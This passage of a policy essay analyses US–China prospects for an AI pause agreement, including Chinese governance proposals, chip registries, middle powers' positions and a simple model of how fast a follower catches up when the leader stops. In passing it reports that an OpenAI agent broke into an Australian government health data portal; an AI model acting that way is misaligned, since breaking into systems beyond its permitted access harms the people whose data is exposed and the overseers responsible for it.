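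The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) sets out Chinese thinking more fully. It calls for a global system centered on the United Nations and criticizes export controls and "technological blockades" as part of a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation. A scholar at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and another at Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese universities.

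Some Chinese scholars, including Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times after the Shenzhen meeting, suspect that the United States wants both countries to manage risks while it keeps its technological lead. Beijing would see a chip registry that foreign inspectors used only in China as another export control, so the United States would have to accept the same inspections. Capping each country's chips at their present number would also preserve the American lead, and China might ask for something in return.

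China already has some of the domestic rules that an agreement would need. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a flexible system in which Chinese regulators require developers to register and test their models. The test results could help show whether a model had reached a shared threshold for a pause, but the United States would need a way to check them.

An agreement between only these two countries would leave gaps. A hardwired pause would also need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Germany, which are home to suppliers that chip factories can't easily replace. Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries' data centers, and any such country could host a secret training run unless it joined the agreement. Countries with no frontier developer are exposed to the risks too. Australia, for example, reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

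So far, many middle powers have put more effort into tests and common standards than into stopping development. The 27 nations that promised in 2024 to develop shared risk thresholds didn't agree on a pause. Singapore has published guidance on generative AI, and Saudi Arabia has published principles that stress safety and reliability. Poorer countries want help to develop their own AI, and the World Internet Conference report treats this help as part of global governance. They may resist a pause that leaves a few rich countries with all the approved models, unless the agreement guarantees them access to those models.

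### The objection that restraint hands the lead to China

The objection assumes that China would keep advancing at about the same speed if American companies slowed down, and so would erase a six-month lead in six months. But followers learn from leaders by reading their research, copying their products and sometimes stealing their methods, and when the leader stops, followers have less and less left to copy.

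Gan represents this with a simple rule:

follower's speed = own research + copying rate × remaining gap

Suppose a leader has stopped completely and is 100 points ahead of a follower. In the first month the follower closes 16.7 points, 13.3 by copying and 3.4 through its own research. Copying slows as the gap shrinks, adding only about 6.6 points a month when half the gap remains. Near the end, the follower advances at little more than 3.4 points a month. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months, compared with six at the initial speed.

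This supports a limited pause by the United States alone, but it isn't independent evidence that the country could safely stop for 12 months. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project and worked out how much copying they implied. If China relies less on copying, it would catch up sooner. It may well rely less, since the Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese researchers as very inventive even with far less computing power. In *America First*, mtslive claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore set the pace of AI progress alone.

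A country that slows down alone can also make the world less safe. In Gan's model, a ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere rises from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up having done far less safety research. Limits that spread the delay over the whole period do much better. These percentages assume a pessimistic scenario, but they show why a country that slows down alone should watch its rival's progress as well as its own models.

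Supporters of pacing often answer the objection by pointing to export controls, which could widen the lead and allow a longer pause. In Gan's model, tighter limits on chips, represented by a one-quarter cut in the speed of the follower's own research, raise the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Better protection of American methods, represented by halving the rate of copying, raises it to 14.9 months. Security against theft might therefore delay the follower longer than further restrictions on chips, although Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be to achieve.

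The United States tightened its chip restrictions again on November 16, and the changes include limits on chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. Fist and colleagues think a longer lead would also strengthen the American position in negotiations. But Trump acknowledged a drawback of restrictions when he said that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own. If China catches up, a future agreement will have to track chips from a supply chain that the United States and its allies can't shut off, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories from the start.
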